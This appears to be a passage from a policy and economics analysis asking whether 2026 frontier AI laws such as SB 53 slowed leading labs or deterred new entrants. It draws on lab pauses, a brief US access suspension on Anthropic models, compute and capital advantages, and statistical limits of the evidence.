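Companies chose three of these slowdowns themselves, but the law may have influenced those decisions. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and a lab that expects stricter laws may want to look careful. Still, accidents and the labs' own worries about their models explain the slowdowns much better than any duty in the statutes does.

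The government imposed only the June restriction, and it didn't use a frontier AI law. On June 12, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, it barred all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, though Anthropic understood it to be a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the company couldn't easily separate users by nationality on a shared service, so it switched both models off for everyone. By July 1 the Commerce Department had lifted the controls, still without explaining them, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026).

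The order was closer to a licensing regulator's refusal than anything in the frontier laws. Anthropic kept selling its older models while the order was in force, and five months later it held the record on Epoch's index. An entrant with a single model and running costs of $1 billion a year would have spent about $50 million while the order was in force, with nothing to sell. One episode can't establish a pattern, but it fits the theory that sudden restrictions on sales do the most harm to companies with one product.

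These interruptions would be hard to detect in the capability data. If the frontier gains eight points on Epoch's index in four months, as the open-weight gap implies, a lab that stopped completely for two weeks would lose about one point, and OpenAI stopped only part of its training. A single release can move a lab further than that. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, found that Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 166, was closer to the frontier than any Gemini model had been since February. This is weak evidence that the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic helped Google, because less than three weeks later Fable 5.2 was eight points ahead of Argon, about as far as open-weight models had trailed the frontier earlier in the year.

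### Chips, money, people and customers

The leading labs have large advantages that would exist without any regulation, starting with computing power. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the world's new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, so each quarter's additions are about two and a half times as large as those of a year earlier. An entrant that spends $2 billion on computing this year would have to buy two and a half times as much next year to keep its share of new capacity. If prices fell by 30%, that would cost $3.5 billion. The extra $1.5 billion is 150 times the hypothetical $10 million compliance bill. Since 2022, the United States has received 72% of global computing power and China about 10%.

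Gan cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, which show that at least 73% of its spending on computing went to research and other uses besides serving paying customers. A rival with enough computing to serve as many customers would still need far more to match the lab's research. Money doesn't always secure more computing. Anthropic says demand for computing has historically exceeded the capacity available to it.

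A company that already has revenue can raise capital more easily. Anthropic has also sold shares to the public, at an offering price of $83, and can now sell more to pay for more chips. A challenger with little revenue has to persuade private investors to fund it again every year or two, in growing amounts.

Competition for researchers is just as expensive. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. One such bonus would cover a $7 million annual compliance bill for 14 years. New labs can also lose the people who persuaded investors to fund them. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in 2025, but two of its co-founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

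Google benefits most from distribution, meaning a company's existing routes to customers. It can put Gemini into its search engine and Android phones, and Apple agreed in January 2026 to use Gemini technology in a new version of its assistant, Siri. A challenger with an equally good model would still have to find its customers one by one. Regulation could increase any of these advantages, for instance if big customers bought only from suppliers with a safety certificate. But a fee of a few million dollars adds very little to them.

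### Why sixteen months can't settle the question

Serious entrants to the frontier are so rare that even a very harmful rule could have had no visible effect yet. If five normally appeared per decade, at random times, the expected number in sixteen months would be two-thirds, and the chance of seeing none would be 51%. If the rules halved the rate of entry, that chance would rise to 72%. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that the rules had halved entry or had no effect, and then saw no entrants, should raise the probability of halved entry only from 50% to 58%.

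Many companies decided whether to build frontier models before the rules applied. Raising money, reserving chips and building a data centre take a long time, so a lab that launched a model in 2026 may have committed to the project in 2024. Effects on projects begun since then may not be visible until 2027 or later. The big labs had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, which makes their behaviour before and after the law look more alike than it otherwise would.

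The rules were also mild. None of them made a lab wait for approval, and the European Commission had no power to fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. A company that can easily pay $7 million a year for compliance might not survive a six-month wait for approval. Nobody has yet imposed a strict limit, so the acceleration under these rules doesn't show that one would fail to slow the frontier. The labs' own pauses don't show what a strict limit would do either, because they were short and partial, and each company could end its own whenever it liked.

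Even a longer record would need a comparison group of similar companies that the rules didn't cover. Every leading American lab does business in California and sells in Europe, so the rules cover all of them. Chinese developers escape many of the rules but have fewer chips, different investors and a different government, so a change in their position could have many other causes. Smaller American developers are exempt from most of the duties, but they were already growing or failing for reasons unrelated to compliance.

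New York and Illinois won't provide a comparison group when their laws take effect in January 2027, because the large developers they cover mostly have the same duties in California already. Comparing a state that required testing before release with neighbours that didn't could also miss the law's effect, because a lab usually develops one model for all its markets. If it delayed the model everywhere to satisfy the strictest state, the neighbouring states would get it late too.
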